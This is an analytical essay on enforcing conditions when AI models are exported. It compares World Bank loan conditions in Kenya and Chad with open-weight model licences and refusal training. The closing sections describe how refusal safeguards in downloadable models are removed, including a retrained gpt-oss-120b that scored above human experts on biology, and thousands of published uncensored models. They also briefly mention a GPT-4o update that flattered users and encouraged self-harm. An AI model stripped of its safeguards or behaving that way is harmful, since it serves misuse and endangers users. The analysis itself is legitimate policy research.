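The reform itself was also flawed, because it never explicitly aimed to cut the board's buying price, which would have been the surest way to shrink the board. The board paid well above the export price, so most farmers preferred to sell to it, and it could export the surplus only at a loss. In the early 1980s its reserves were often 40% to 60% above target. Kenya could have honoured every limit on paperwork and lorry loads and still had a very large state buyer.

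The Bank had reasons to keep paying. Kenya was doing better than most African borrowers in the 1980s, and donors did not want to punish it unduly. It was also a Western ally in the Cold War. O'Brien and Ryan think the government almost certainly learned from this leniency that it did not need to comply fully, which would explain why it did not expect the suspension of 1991.

### Did Kenya sell the same reform four times?

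The best-known version comes from the economist Paul Collier. O'Brien and Ryan quote a 1997 essay in which Collier wrote that, over fifteen years, Kenya "sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times" and reversed it each time after receiving the money. Collier (2001), in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*, puts the number at five but does not list the occasions. An article published by the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a British think tank, also gives five but does not mention that the reform was agricultural.

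Four is a reasonable count of the loans, since the Bank sought changes to the maize market in 1980, 1982, 1986 and 1991. A fifth could be the 1993 agreement or the Bank's attempts to deregulate through farm projects in the 1970s, but this is a guess.

In the case study, Kenya repeatedly promised the reform in return for money but seldom carried it out, so it did not have a reform to reverse every time. Little happened after the 1980 loan, and the restructuring agreed in 1986 never took place. The government took a step towards reform and then reversed it after the 1982 loan and again under the 1991 loan, and the second time it lost part of the money.

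O'Brien and Ryan accept that Kenyan officials sometimes signed agreements they knew they could not keep, but only in a few cases. At other times, lenders were dealing with Treasury officials who wanted the reform but lacked the political support to deliver it. The word "sold" can therefore also mislead, because it suggests a single seller acting in bad faith. The events of 1991 fit O'Brien and Ryan's account, since a ministry announced the 44-bag limit and the board revoked it three months later. An AI exporter could have the same problem if it agreed limits on surveillance with a sympathetic technology ministry but the police then ran the system.

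O'Brien and Ryan had a stake in the subject, however. They were writing for the Bank, and their study names Ryan, a former senior Treasury official, among the key reformers.

Collier's explanation of the reversals is more useful than the number of them. He argues that a government has little reason to keep a reform it does not want once the aid has arrived, and that a government that wants the reform normally does not need aid to adopt it. The argument is weaker for a divided government, where reformers in the Treasury may need the condition for the same reason as the ministers who asked the IMF for one.

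### Price controls, a reform that lasted

In the early 1980s the government controlled the prices of almost all goods in Kenya. Businesses had to justify each price increase by their costs and often waited a long time for permission. As with maize, lenders made removing these controls part of their loan programmes.

Between 1983 and 1991 the number of products under one of the two main price orders fell from 56 to 6, and under the other from 87 to 29. By 1994 the government had removed all the remaining controls. O'Brien and Ryan credit a small group of officials who worked on the problem year after year. The finance minister usually announced in the annual budget speech which goods would be freed next. Businesses, which had long considered price controls one of their two main grievances, strongly supported the change.

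This reform survived the crisis of March 1993, when the government indicated that it would reimpose price controls but never did. Prices also remained free after the IMF and the Bank stopped their loans in 1997 and 1998, leaving Kenya with almost no such funding.

O'Brien and Ryan conclude that ownership and political will matter more than the amount of aid. The contrast between freeing prices and freeing the maize trade supports them, but it also shows that the people who can undo a reform must share that ownership. The Treasury favoured both changes and could free most prices largely by itself, which fits the IMF evaluators' finding that compliance was better in areas run by finance ministries. Freeing the maize trade also required the cooperation of the board, the president, district officials and the police. Meilink cites reports that police kept harassing traders and demanding fines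 after the government had raised the movement limit.

Ownership may not be the whole explanation, because the two reforms were not equally difficult. The government freed manufactured goods first and kept controls on most staple foods for longer. Abolishing a price order takes one decision and requires no institutional reform. O'Brien and Ryan note that Kenya's reformers did well with changes they could make by decree, sometimes before opponents had time to organise.

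### How much Kenya changed overall

O'Brien and Ryan think critics have underestimated how much Kenya reformed. They concede that Kenya looks like a reluctant reformer, with a record no better than the African average, if judged by the deadlines in its loan agreements. But over almost twenty years it freed prices, interest rates, imports and foreign exchange, and it cut its highest tariff from 170% to 25% in a decade. They count backtracking in only three areas: trade in the early 1980s, charges for public services, and cereals.

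Some of these changes went further than lenders had asked for. In 1990 the Bank had asked only for better management of the system for rationing foreign currency. The government began to open a legal parallel market in late 1991 and extended it in 1992, while donors were withholding aid.

It is less clear how much of this the loans achieved. Swamy believes that Kenya would probably not have liberalised trade without steady lending from the Bank, but that the same money may have helped it put off reforming the civil service and the cereals board. O'Brien and Ryan think lenders mattered less. They think the promise of money could hurry a desperate government into an agreement, as it did in 1980–82 and 1993, but whether Kenya carried it out depended much more on its own politics and economy.

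## Chad's oil revenue law: a condition rewritten once the money flowed

Kenya's lenders paid in instalments and could withhold the next one when the government broke a promise. In the late 1990s, the World Bank offered to back an oil pipeline in Chad, but once the pipeline was built, the Bank would have nothing comparable left to withhold. In return for the Bank's support, Chad passed a law that reserved most of its oil income for reducing poverty and saved part of it for future generations. Parliament rewrote the law in December 2005, just over two years after the first oil exports.

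### Why the Bank could set terms

Conoco found oil in southern Chad in 1973, but civil war and low prices kept it in the ground for thirty years. Chad has no coast, so exporting the oil required a 1,070-kilometre pipeline, mostly through Cameroon. Arbogast (2009), who worked in finance at Exxon, the project's lead company, explains in *Project Financing & Political Risk Mitigation* that the oil companies feared one government or the other would demand better terms as soon as they had spent their money. Poor countries rarely default on the World Bank, so the companies wanted it involved, hoping its presence would make both governments more careful.

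The companies and their commercial banks refused to go ahead without an international development lender, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). This gave the Bank a great deal of influence, even though it and its private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), lent only about $338 million, or 9% of the expected cost. Only $37 million of the pipeline lending went to Chad's government, which used it to buy shares in the pipeline companies.

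The Bank knew that oil money had worsened corruption and conflict in other poor countries, and campaigners warned that it would do the same in Chad. The Bank therefore wanted the revenue law in place first. Chad adopted the law on 11 January 1999, and the Bank's Board approved the project in June 2000.

### The revenue law and its safeguards

The law covered royalties, which the companies paid on the oil they produced, and dividends from Chad's pipeline shares. Of the royalties, 10% went to a Future Generations Fund held abroad, 72% to "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads, 4.5% to the oil-producing region and 13.5% to the general budget. Dividends followed almost the same split, without the regional share. The law did not cover income tax on the oil companies. That seemed a small gap at the time, because the forecasts showed no such tax until 2014, but Chad began collecting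 it in 2006.

The companies paid the royalties and dividends into a Citibank account in London. Money from the account first repaid the loans from the World Bank and the European Investment Bank, the European Union's lender, and the rest went to Chad. Under the loan agreements, a suspension of World Bank lending also froze transfers out of the account. Arbogast points out that the Bank lost this control once the money reached commercial banks in Chad, where the government could send soldiers to collect it. The Bank also could not stop Chad from bringing the Future Generations Fund home.

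In Chad, a nine-member committee had to endorse spending from the oil account. A Supreme Court judge chaired it, and four members represented civil society, including the trade unions. The committee could object to a project, but it did not control the money and could not enforce its decisions.

### From first oil to the Bank's exit

The first dispute began within months of the Bank's approval. In August 2000 Chad spent much of a $25 million signing bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. The Bank thought the purchase contradicted the spirit of the deal. The government replied that the agreement did not cover the bonus and that it had arranged the purchase earlier, and the Bank's evaluators accept both points.

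Exports began in October 2003, more than a year early, and prices then rose far above forecasts. The plan had assumed $14.64 a barrel for 2005, whereas American crude averaged about $50 that year. Chad's lower-quality oil sold at a discount, but the government still received almost $4.4 billion between 2003 and 2008, about 17 times the projected amount.

In early 2005 the government asked the Bank to relax the law. The Bank urged it to give the arrangements more time, but parliament amended the law on 29 December. The amendment abolished the Future Generations Fund, freeing the $36 million already saved. It also added security, justice and territorial administration to the priority sectors and let the government change the list by decree. The general budget's share rose from 15% to 30%, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad*.

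On 6 January 2006 the Bank suspended about $124 million in aid, which automatically froze the London account. The International Crisis Group's *Oil in Chad* (2010) describes how the government then ordered the oil companies to pay the state directly or stop work, and threatened to shut down production if the Bank did not lift its sanctions. After obtaining a waiver from the World Bank and the EIB, the companies temporarily withheld their payments to the account at the government's request.

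The Bank eased its suspension in late April, three days before Chad's deadline for halting exports, as Mekay (2006) reported for the news agency IPS. Rebels had attacked the capital, N'Djamena, earlier that month. Under an interim deal, the Bank accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund and released part of the frozen money. Chad promised to devote 70% of its whole budget to the priority sectors, which no longer included security. The two sides confirmed the target in a July memorandum.

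Chad missed the target in 2007, spending about 58% of its budget on the priority sectors, mainly because military spending rose sharply. In February 2008, rebels reached the gates of the presidential palace before government forces drove them back. President Idriss Déby declared a state of emergency and gave himself the power to approve the budget by decree, which bypassed the oversight committee.

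The Bank first asked informally in March 2008 whether Chad would repay its loans early, and asked directly in August. Chad repaid $65.7 million on 5 September. Four days later, the Bank announced that it could no longer support the project, in a statement reproduced in Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008). The International Crisis Group describes the repayment as Chad's offer, but the evaluators and Chad's own government say that the Bank requested it. The payment came to less than two weeks of that year's oil revenue, so Chad could easily afford it.

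### Which safeguards lasted

The safeguards lasted for very different lengths of time, depending largely on who could undo them.

| Safeguard | Who could undo it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Fund | Chad's parliament | Until December 2005 |
| Original revenue shares | Chad's parliament | Until December 2005 |
| Power to freeze the London account | The Bank, by agreement; the oil companies, by not paying in | Used in January 2006; largely given up that July |
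| Independent oversight committee | Chad's government, by replacing members | Until 2007–08 |
| Limits on Chad selling its own oil | The EIB, by accepting repayment; the oil companies, by not enforcing them | Until 2010 |
| Share for the oil-producing region | Chad's government | Still in force in 2009 |
| Environmental rules for the pipeline | The oil companies and IFC | Still in force in 2009 |

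The London account was the only safeguard that put immediate financial pressure on the government. Parliament could quickly rewrite the revenue law, but it could not release money held in a London bank. The freeze therefore did not depend on Chad's cooperation, and it brought the government back to negotiations within about two months.

One person told the evaluators that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". It was weak because it relied on the oil companies to keep paying in. The companies could not move their wells out of Chad, wanted new concessions, and feared that Chad would replace them with Chinese competitors. In January 2007 the China National Petroleum Company did buy into Chad's oil industry.

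Chad also had enough cash to wait because it could draw on money already in its local banks and on the savings from the Future Generations Fund. The account could hold back only future income, so each month of normal payments before the dispute had made the government a little less vulnerable.

Arbogast argues that the Bank's forceful response restored the essence of the original terms. This seems too generous, because the Future Generations Fund was gone and the Bank had given up its best means of enforcement. By Arbogast's own account, the 2006 deal moved most oil revenue into a category that passed automatically to Chad. The Bank had in effect exchanged control over part of Chad's income for a promise about all of it, so when it suspended lending again in 2008, it could not freeze the money.

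The EIB's conditions lasted two years longer than the World Bank's. Its loans barred Chad from selling its share of the oil directly on the world market and required the companies to prevent such sales. The companies soon gave in to Chad, but the EIB held out until 2010, when it too accepted early repayment, which ended the conditions because they depended on the loans.

The regional share lasted instead because Chad's government was content to keep it, so, like Kenya's price controls, it needed little enforcement. The government kept the share when it amended the law and went on paying into it, although the Bank could no longer have insisted. By contrast, it had reportedly opposed the Future Generations Fund from the start.

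### How the Bank lost its leverage

In 2000 the Bank could prevent Chad from receiving any oil revenue by refusing to take part. By 2006 the pipeline was carrying oil, and the Bank could threaten only to withhold its own aid and, as long as the companies cooperated, to block the payments passing through London. The aid it suspended was small compared with the $2.5 billion that Chad earned from oil between 2003 and 2007.

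*An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (Gould and Winters, 2007) explains the case with the general theory that bargaining power shifts towards the host country after a foreign investor has committed its money. The case is relevant to AI exports because the World Bank could not take back the benefit it had given Chad.

High oil prices made the change faster and larger but did not cause all of it. At the forecast price, Chad would have had much less money to repay the loans or replace lost aid, and would probably have complied for longer. But it would still have had a working pipeline that the Bank could not remove.

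Arbogast suggests that a better-designed law could have survived. He proposes keeping more of the money in accounts abroad, releasing part of any windfall for the government to spend freely, and training officials before the oil arrived. Releasing some of the windfall might well have reduced the pressure to change the law. Stronger control over the accounts would have helped only up to a point, because a government with enough revenue could still repay the loan that control depended on.

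### What the evaluators found

The Independent Evaluation Group rated the programme unsatisfactory, although the pipeline itself was a technical and financial success. It blamed the failure mainly on a lack of government ownership. Bank staff and consultants had largely designed the revenue law, and one interviewee called Chad's ownership "a ventriloquist act". Yet Déby had endorsed the law in public at every opportunity, and some senior officials sincerely supported it. The evaluators concluded that the Bank could not have properly tested the government's commitment until the oil money arrived.

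The evaluators went further and argued that no other design could have achieved the programme's aims without that commitment. Nobody can test this claim. They also found serious faults in the design. The law set a minimum share of spending for the priority sectors, with little regard for what the money bought. Chad therefore had a reason to spend quickly, whether or not the spending was useful.

Health and education suffered most. The government built 14 hospitals and 85 health centres without providing enough staff, equipment or medicines, and the evaluators expected them to stand idle for years. It built standard six-classroom schools regardless of how many children lived nearby, and each block of classrooms cost twice as much as one funded from the ordinary budget. All these buildings counted towards the spending target, so a government could have met it while doing little to improve services.

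Some other results were better. Chad's paved roads grew from 300 kilometres in 2001 to 1,200 in 2008, and the share of people with access to clean water rose from 34% to 48% between 2000 and 2007. But child mortality did not improve, and governance became markedly worse. Chad fell from the 22nd percentile to the 5th on an international index of control of corruption over the same years. The evaluators were careful not to blame the programme directly for this decline.

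### The case for Chad's government

In its reply to the evaluators, Chad's government argued that attacks by rebels armed by Sudan, especially those of April 2006 and February 2008, forced it to spend heavily on defence and reconstruction. Chad had also halved its army in 1998, partly to win the Bank's support. Gould and Winters (2012), in *Petroleum blues*, are critical of Déby but think he survived the attacks in no small part because of weapons bought with oil money. If so, full compliance might have brought the government down, and a lender cannot expect any government to accept that for the sake of a spending target.

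The timing weakens this defence. Parliament changed the law four months before the first attack on the capital, and the government had bought arms with the signing bonus in 2000, well before the war in Darfur destabilised Chad. Security was already deteriorating by 2005, after a mutiny in the presidential guard in 2004 and the arrival of refugees from Sudan. But Déby had also just removed the limit on presidential terms, which gave opponents another grievance, and oil had made the presidency much more lucrative. Gould and Winters think the revenue helped to reignite the conflict that the government then used to justify its military spending.

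The government also appealed to sovereignty. The money belonged to Chad, and in January 2006 its economy minister complained that the Bank was treating Chadians as guinea pigs for a new form of governance. The government later said that parliament, not the executive, had changed the law, which the evaluators found hard to reconcile with the government's own letters to the Bank. But a parliament that can pass a law can normally amend it, and the Bank had chosen to put its main condition into Chadian law. The condition was also in the loan agreement, but if Chad breached it, the Bank was entitled to do little more than stop lending or ask for its money back.

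The complaint about rigidity is stronger. Officials who had struggled to manage one budget had to run four separate ones, for oil money, foreign aid, debt relief and ordinary revenue. The law also made no provision for a windfall. The government says its budgets stayed close to the agreed shares until the attacks began, and the evaluators broadly agree, but its actual spending did not stay close to them. Between 2004 and 2006 it spent 77% of the money budgeted for the priority sectors and 96% of that budgeted for everything else.

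### Did the project do some good?

The evaluators believe that Chad would probably have spent less on the priority sectors without the Bank's involvement. Those sectors' share of spending rose from 49% to 58% between 2004 and 2007, and about a quarter of spending from Chad's own revenue went to health, education and rural development. These figures support the Bank's case, but they cannot show how much of the increase was due to the Bank, because a government whose income has multiplied is likely to build more roads and schools anyway.

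The evidence is better for the environmental rules, which went well beyond usual practice for such projects in Africa. The oil companies carried them out, outside experts inspected the work, and IFC kept monitoring it after the Bank left. Chad also published its oil revenue with an openness the evaluators considered almost unique in Africa, although its spending remained opaque.

How much credit the Bank deserves also depends on whether the pipeline needed its backing. Arbogast thinks the financing would have collapsed without the Bank and Chad would have lost its best chance of development. The evaluators think rising oil prices would have led someone to build the pipeline a year or two later, with weaker protection for people and the environment. Both could be right, since nobody in 2000 knew how far prices would rise. If the evaluators are right, the Bank's leverage was temporary from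 the start, because a few years of high prices would have made its backing unnecessary.

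## Usage restrictions in the licences of downloadable models

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the conditions set by the company that published them are terms in a licence. Recipients will follow those terms only if they agree with them or fear the consequences of a breach. The company has no equivalent of the London account through which Chad's oil money passed, which gave the World Bank some hold over Chad for a few years.

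A licence gives permission, usually with conditions, to do something the owner could otherwise forbid. Licences for open-source software mostly set conditions on copying, so a programmer who passes the software on may have to credit its author or publish any changes. Some AI developers have added usage restrictions, which forbid particular uses of a model whether or not anyone copies it.

### What Llama and Gemma users agree to

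Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), almost anyone may use, copy, change and share the Llama 4 models free of charge. Users accept the agreement, along with the list of forbidden uses in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, by clicking a button or by using the model. Many of the forbidden uses, such as fraud, human trafficking and incitement to violence, are already crimes in most countries. Others are lawful activities for which a government might well want AI, including military work, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure.

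Meta also forbids users to deliberately remove the model's safety measures, which would include training away its refusals. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has no such clause, so Meta added it later.

Some terms depend on who the recipient is. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission from Meta. People and companies based in the European Union get no rights to any Llama 4 model that handles more than text, although they may use products that contain one.

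Anyone who shares Llama 4, or a product containing it, must include a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma models released before version 4, are stricter about later users. A developer who shares one of these models must write Google's restrictions into its agreement with the next user as "an enforceable provision". The same applies to derivative models, which Google defines to include models trained on Gemma's answers to imitate it. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* also lets the company change the list of forbidden uses, so a user could breach the policy without doing anything new.

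If a user breaks the terms, Meta or Google can end the agreement, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Either company can also sue in California. But neither agreement gives the company the right to inspect a user's machines, so it would have to rely on the user's word that the files had been deleted. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, which suggests that it relies at least partly on outsiders to notice them.

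Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no way into a copy on a ministry's own server.

### Terms on the newest models

Google has now dropped its usage restrictions for new Gemma models. *Gemma 4* (2026), published in April, announced that the new version would be the first under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 requires people who share the model to keep the licence text and notices, but it does not list forbidden uses. A police force that used Gemma 4 to monitor journalists might break its own country's law, but it would not breach the model's licence.

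Google said it made the change because developers want autonomy, control and clarity without having to navigate "prescriptive terms of service". It also advertised local control, presenting Gemma as a basis for public services that governments run themselves, such as a licensing system in Ukraine. The old terms still apply to earlier versions, but they have probably lost much of their practical effect because a user who dislikes them can now switch to Gemma 4.

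Other companies still write their own licences. Amazon (2026) used its own when it released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a report by the German technology site KIberblick, describes that licence as generous but not open source. Meta has released a newer family of models, Muse, so its future terms may differ from those of Llama 4.

### What happens to the terms downstream

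People who download a model often fine-tune it and publish the result, which others then build on. Usage restrictions are supposed to continue to apply at each step.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared licences in 320,065 pairs, each consisting of a derivative model and the model it came from. The licences differed in about 15% of the pairs.

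They then tried to arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that matched the direction of as many changes as possible. The best order matched 84% of them. Gemma's terms came first, followed by those for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which means that people who changed the licence usually moved away from these terms. When the developer of a Gemma derivative changed the licence, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, another open-source licence without usage restrictions. However, the order does not always run from stricter to looser licences, since MIT comes before the terms for Llama 3.3.

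Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain much of the change. In the same records, the descriptions of derivative models were on average about half as long as those of their parents, and about 30% of derivative models had a description marked as automatically generated. Someone who lets a program write the documentation may not have thought about the licence.

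Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into finished software. They collected the licences of 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for projects that used any of about 9,000 popular ones. They kept only projects whose code loaded a model rather than merely mentioning it, which left about 136,000. They then used a program to identify each project's licences.

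In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application, the application omitted restrictive terms from the model's licence. Most of these cases involved licences written specifically for AI models, which are the ones that contain usage restrictions. Applications almost never kept these licences.

| Type of licence on the model | Typical condition | Applications with the same type of licence |
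|---|---|---|
| Permissive, such as Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and credit the author | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | Publish changed versions on the same terms | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | No commercial use | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | A weaker form of copyleft | 1.7% |
| AI-specific | Usage restrictions that later users must also receive | 0.4% |

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one defines a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against two existing sets of compatibility rules, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of cases. They attribute the gap to the fact that those rules were designed for ordinary software and do not cover AI-specific terms. That is a good reason to prefer the new rules, but it also means that the 35.5% figure rests mainly on how their authors read the AI licences.

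Counting all these links as breaches is also questionable because many programs contain no model, only a line of code that downloads one from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. Meta requires people who distribute Llama, or a product that contains it, to pass on the agreement, and a programmer who has published only that line of code has arguably distributed neither. The evidence from Laufer and colleagues is stronger on this point, because a derivative model contains either its parent's weights or changes to those weights.

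A later audit suggests that developers often fail to meet even the easiest conditions. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked only at permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence text and a copyright notice. Of the models labelled with such a licence, 95.8% did not include the text. Of the applications built on models that did have the proper notices, only 5.75% kept them. Developers gain almost nothing by leaving out a text file, so neglect is the most likely reason. For their own licences, 74.2% of the applications included everything required, so programmers evidently know how to do this but do not usually do it for models.

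### Lost clauses and forbidden uses

None of these studies measured what people did with the models, so the 35.5% is not an estimate of misuse. A clinic might fine-tune an early version of Gemma to summarise patients' notes and label the result Apache 2.0, which drops Google's use restrictions, yet never do anything they prohibit. A gang might keep every notice in place and use Llama to write fraudulent emails. Nobody has a good estimate of how often users of downloaded models break the restrictions, because misuse on a private computer leaves no public record.

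Losing these clauses still affects later users. A company that downloads the clinic's model and adapts it for something Google prohibits will have seen only the Apache label, so it has no reason to think the use is forbidden. It may also have no agreement with Google to break.

### Llama and China's military

The best-known prohibited use became public in 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers tied to China's military had adapted Llama for military purposes. Meta's policy explicitly prohibited this.

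Meta had few useful remedies. It could terminate the researchers' licence and demand that they delete the model, but it could not check whether they had. It could sue in California, but a Chinese military institute is unlikely to appear in court there or to keep assets there that the court could seize. It also could not credibly threaten to withhold the next version of Llama from the researchers while publishing the weights for everyone else.

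Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US government agencies working on defence and national security and the companies that support them. The exception reportedly also covered similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Startup Daily, an Australian news site, said the decision appeared to violate Meta's policy.

Meta's exception does not legally contradict its ban on military use, because a company can permit chosen users to do what its standard terms forbid, much as the IMF's Board can waive a loan condition. Meta may well have planned the exception before the report appeared, since three days is a short time to arrange access for agencies in several countries. It kept the ban in its public terms, including the Llama 4 policy of 2025 and the Llama 3 policy that was on its website in 2026.

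The exception for five allied countries makes the ban on military use less like a safety measure and more like an export control, and a weak one if anyone can download the model. The order of events is also awkward for Meta, because if American defence contractors obeyed the ban before the exception, it kept Llama from them while researchers working for a rival military used it.

### Can a developer enforce the terms?

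Meta's difficulty with China was mainly practical. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers would also struggle to enforce their terms against a user in the United States.

Their argument starts from copyright, which gives an ordinary open-source licence its force. The owner of a program can stop anyone from copying it. Someone who breaks the licence's conditions loses permission to copy the program and becomes an infringer, even if they got it from a third party and never dealt with the owner.

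Copyright probably does not protect model weights. In the US it requires a human author, and although people choose the training data and methods, an algorithm sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer generates from a program, but Henderson and Lemley answer that a person wrote the original program, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer may well own the copyright in the software that runs the model, but users can easily replace that software.

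Jewitt and colleagues warned in their 2026 audit that leaving out the licence text could put users in breach of copyright. If Henderson and Lemley are right that model weights have no copyright, omitting the text cannot breach it, and the missing notices matter less. Courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects weights. Henderson and Lemley also cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and EU law, so an exporter could not count on better protection abroad.

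Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. This is a serious weakness for a model that users are free to share. Researchers regularly upload copies and derivatives under different licences, and anyone who downloads one probably has no agreement with the original developer. Google says in its terms that they apply regardless of where a user obtained Gemma, but that wording cannot bind people who never agreed to it.

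Even a user who clicked "I accept" may have a defence. Federal copyright law overrides state contract claims that would in effect create a private copyright, and US appeals courts disagree about how far this goes. Terms that forbid users to build competing products are the most vulnerable. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, are more likely to survive because they protect something other than control over copying. If its claim survived, the developer would still have to show that the breach had caused it a loss, which may be difficult if the victim was someone else.

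Laws against hacking are not much help either. Henderson and Lemley argue that fine-tuning a downloaded model to remove its safeguards is hardly unauthorised access, because the developer has already given the user the entire model.

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. Companies had only suspended some accounts on their own platforms. The 2024 version of the article described what they considered perfect test cases. Licences for image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost always had terms that would prohibit making sexual images of real people without their consent. Many people used the models to make such images, and no developer sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued some website operators, but under California law rather than the licences.

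The lack of lawsuits does not prove that the terms are unenforceable, because AI companies have other reasons to avoid court. Many of them train models on material from websites whose terms forbid it, so a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could hurt them more than it helped. Still, in 2025 there was no example of a developer winning in court to deter users from breaking a model licence.

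### Why some users comply anyway

A large company may follow terms that a court would not enforce. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that such a company may prefer to avoid a long lawsuit even if it would probably win. They have personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Research on contracts also finds that people feel they should keep an agreement even if the law would not make them.

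Some large firms take the licences seriously enough to pass them on. The security company CrowdStrike reproduces Meta's Llama 3.1 licence in its product documentation. *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*, published by the data company Databricks, lists the licence and use policy for each Llama model the company offers and tells customers that they are responsible for complying. These examples are evidence of careful paperwork, but they cannot show whether a customer would have misused Llama without it, and a link to the terms is unlikely to deter a customer who intends to.

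The term most likely to work is probably the one covering companies with more than 700 million users. It applies to very few companies, all of them easy to identify and rich enough to be worth suing, and Meta can often judge from public figures whether they have passed that threshold. But the term protects Meta's business and has little to do with safety. A ban on surveillance or weapons work applies to thousands of unknown users, whose conduct Meta cannot see.

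The terms can also deter well-meaning researchers while criminals ignore them. By Llama 3.2, Meta's licence banned the removal of safety measures, with no exception for researchers testing those measures in good faith. A university that respects the licence may therefore drop a useful study. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers have complained that such terms discourage safety work.

Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to rely on model licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to build in a hidden marker that identifies AI-generated content, and to oblige licensees by contract to keep it. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the marker, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. However, revoking the licence does not stop a downloaded model from working.

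Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures ban harmful uses directly, so that enforcement does not depend on whether a company wants to sue. This makes sense within one country, where the same state can pass the law and prosecute those who break it. It offers an exporter less reassurance, because the recipient country's laws and police then matter most. An exporter worried that a foreign government will use the model against its own citizens would need that government to outlaw its own conduct and enforce the ban.

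## Refusal training in downloadable models

A developer that cannot enforce its licence can still train a model to refuse certain requests. But this behaviour is encoded in the weights, which the recipient can retrain.

### What refusal training changes

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model abilities almost indiscriminately, and that later training mainly brings them out in a form people can use. If they are right, a model trained to decline questions about a dangerous germ still retains what it learned about the germ in pretraining.

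OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, support this view. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the model scored zero on a set of long-answer biology questions because it refused to answer them. The researchers then retrained a copy so that it almost never refused, and gave it extra training in biology. The copy scored higher than human experts on the same questions. The extra training explains part of the improvement, but the researchers found that they could bring refusals close to zero without reducing the model's scores on general science questions.

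Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards such as refusals are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

The exporter has no good way to respond. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the previous version for everyone after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If testers found a serious fault in that model's refusals, OpenAI could not switch its users back in the same way.

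Researchers are trying to make downloaded models easier to trace, either by hiding an identifying pattern in the weights or by testing whether one model descends from another. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an open problem to make such patterns survive later changes to the model. Even a pattern that survived would help only if the exporter could examine the altered model, and a ministry running it on a closed network has no reason to allow that.

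### Three ways to lose the refusals

A recipient can remove refusals on purpose, download a version that somebody else has altered, or weaken them by accident while training the model for something else.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts 3,471 models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. The count is approximate because the company searched by keyword, used an AI model to sort the results, and counted entries on the site rather than distinct sets of weights, so some may be duplicates. The company could not count models that people had altered in private, including any that a government had retrained on its own servers.

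Other users had repackaged each altered model 2.4 times on average, so copies stay available under other accounts and on other sites even if the original disappears. A person who wants a model without refusals can download a copy without having the skill to make one.

Accidental weakening is harder to measure. Suppose a tax office fine-tunes a model on its own letters so that it writes in the right style. The office doesn't intend to weaken the model's refusals, but the training changes the same weights that produce them. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked for this effect in models that other people had fine-tuned and published. On tests with harmful requests, eight versions of a small Llama model scored on average 4.9 percentage points lower than the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. Four versions of a small Qwen model, from the Chinese company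 Alibaba, showed no average drop.

The Llama figure is less reliable than it looks. One of the eight models was Meta's base model, before instruction training, and it accounts for almost half of the total drop. Without it, the average loss is about three points. Another had been deliberately altered to stop it refusing, yet it lost only 1.9 points, which suggests that the score is not a very good measure of refusals. One version became safer, by about six points.

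*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence from a controlled experiment. It took models with a safeguard meant to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The safeguard quickly stopped working. It was not refusal training, but developers add it at the same late stage. Narrow training can also have unexpected effects. An update to the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

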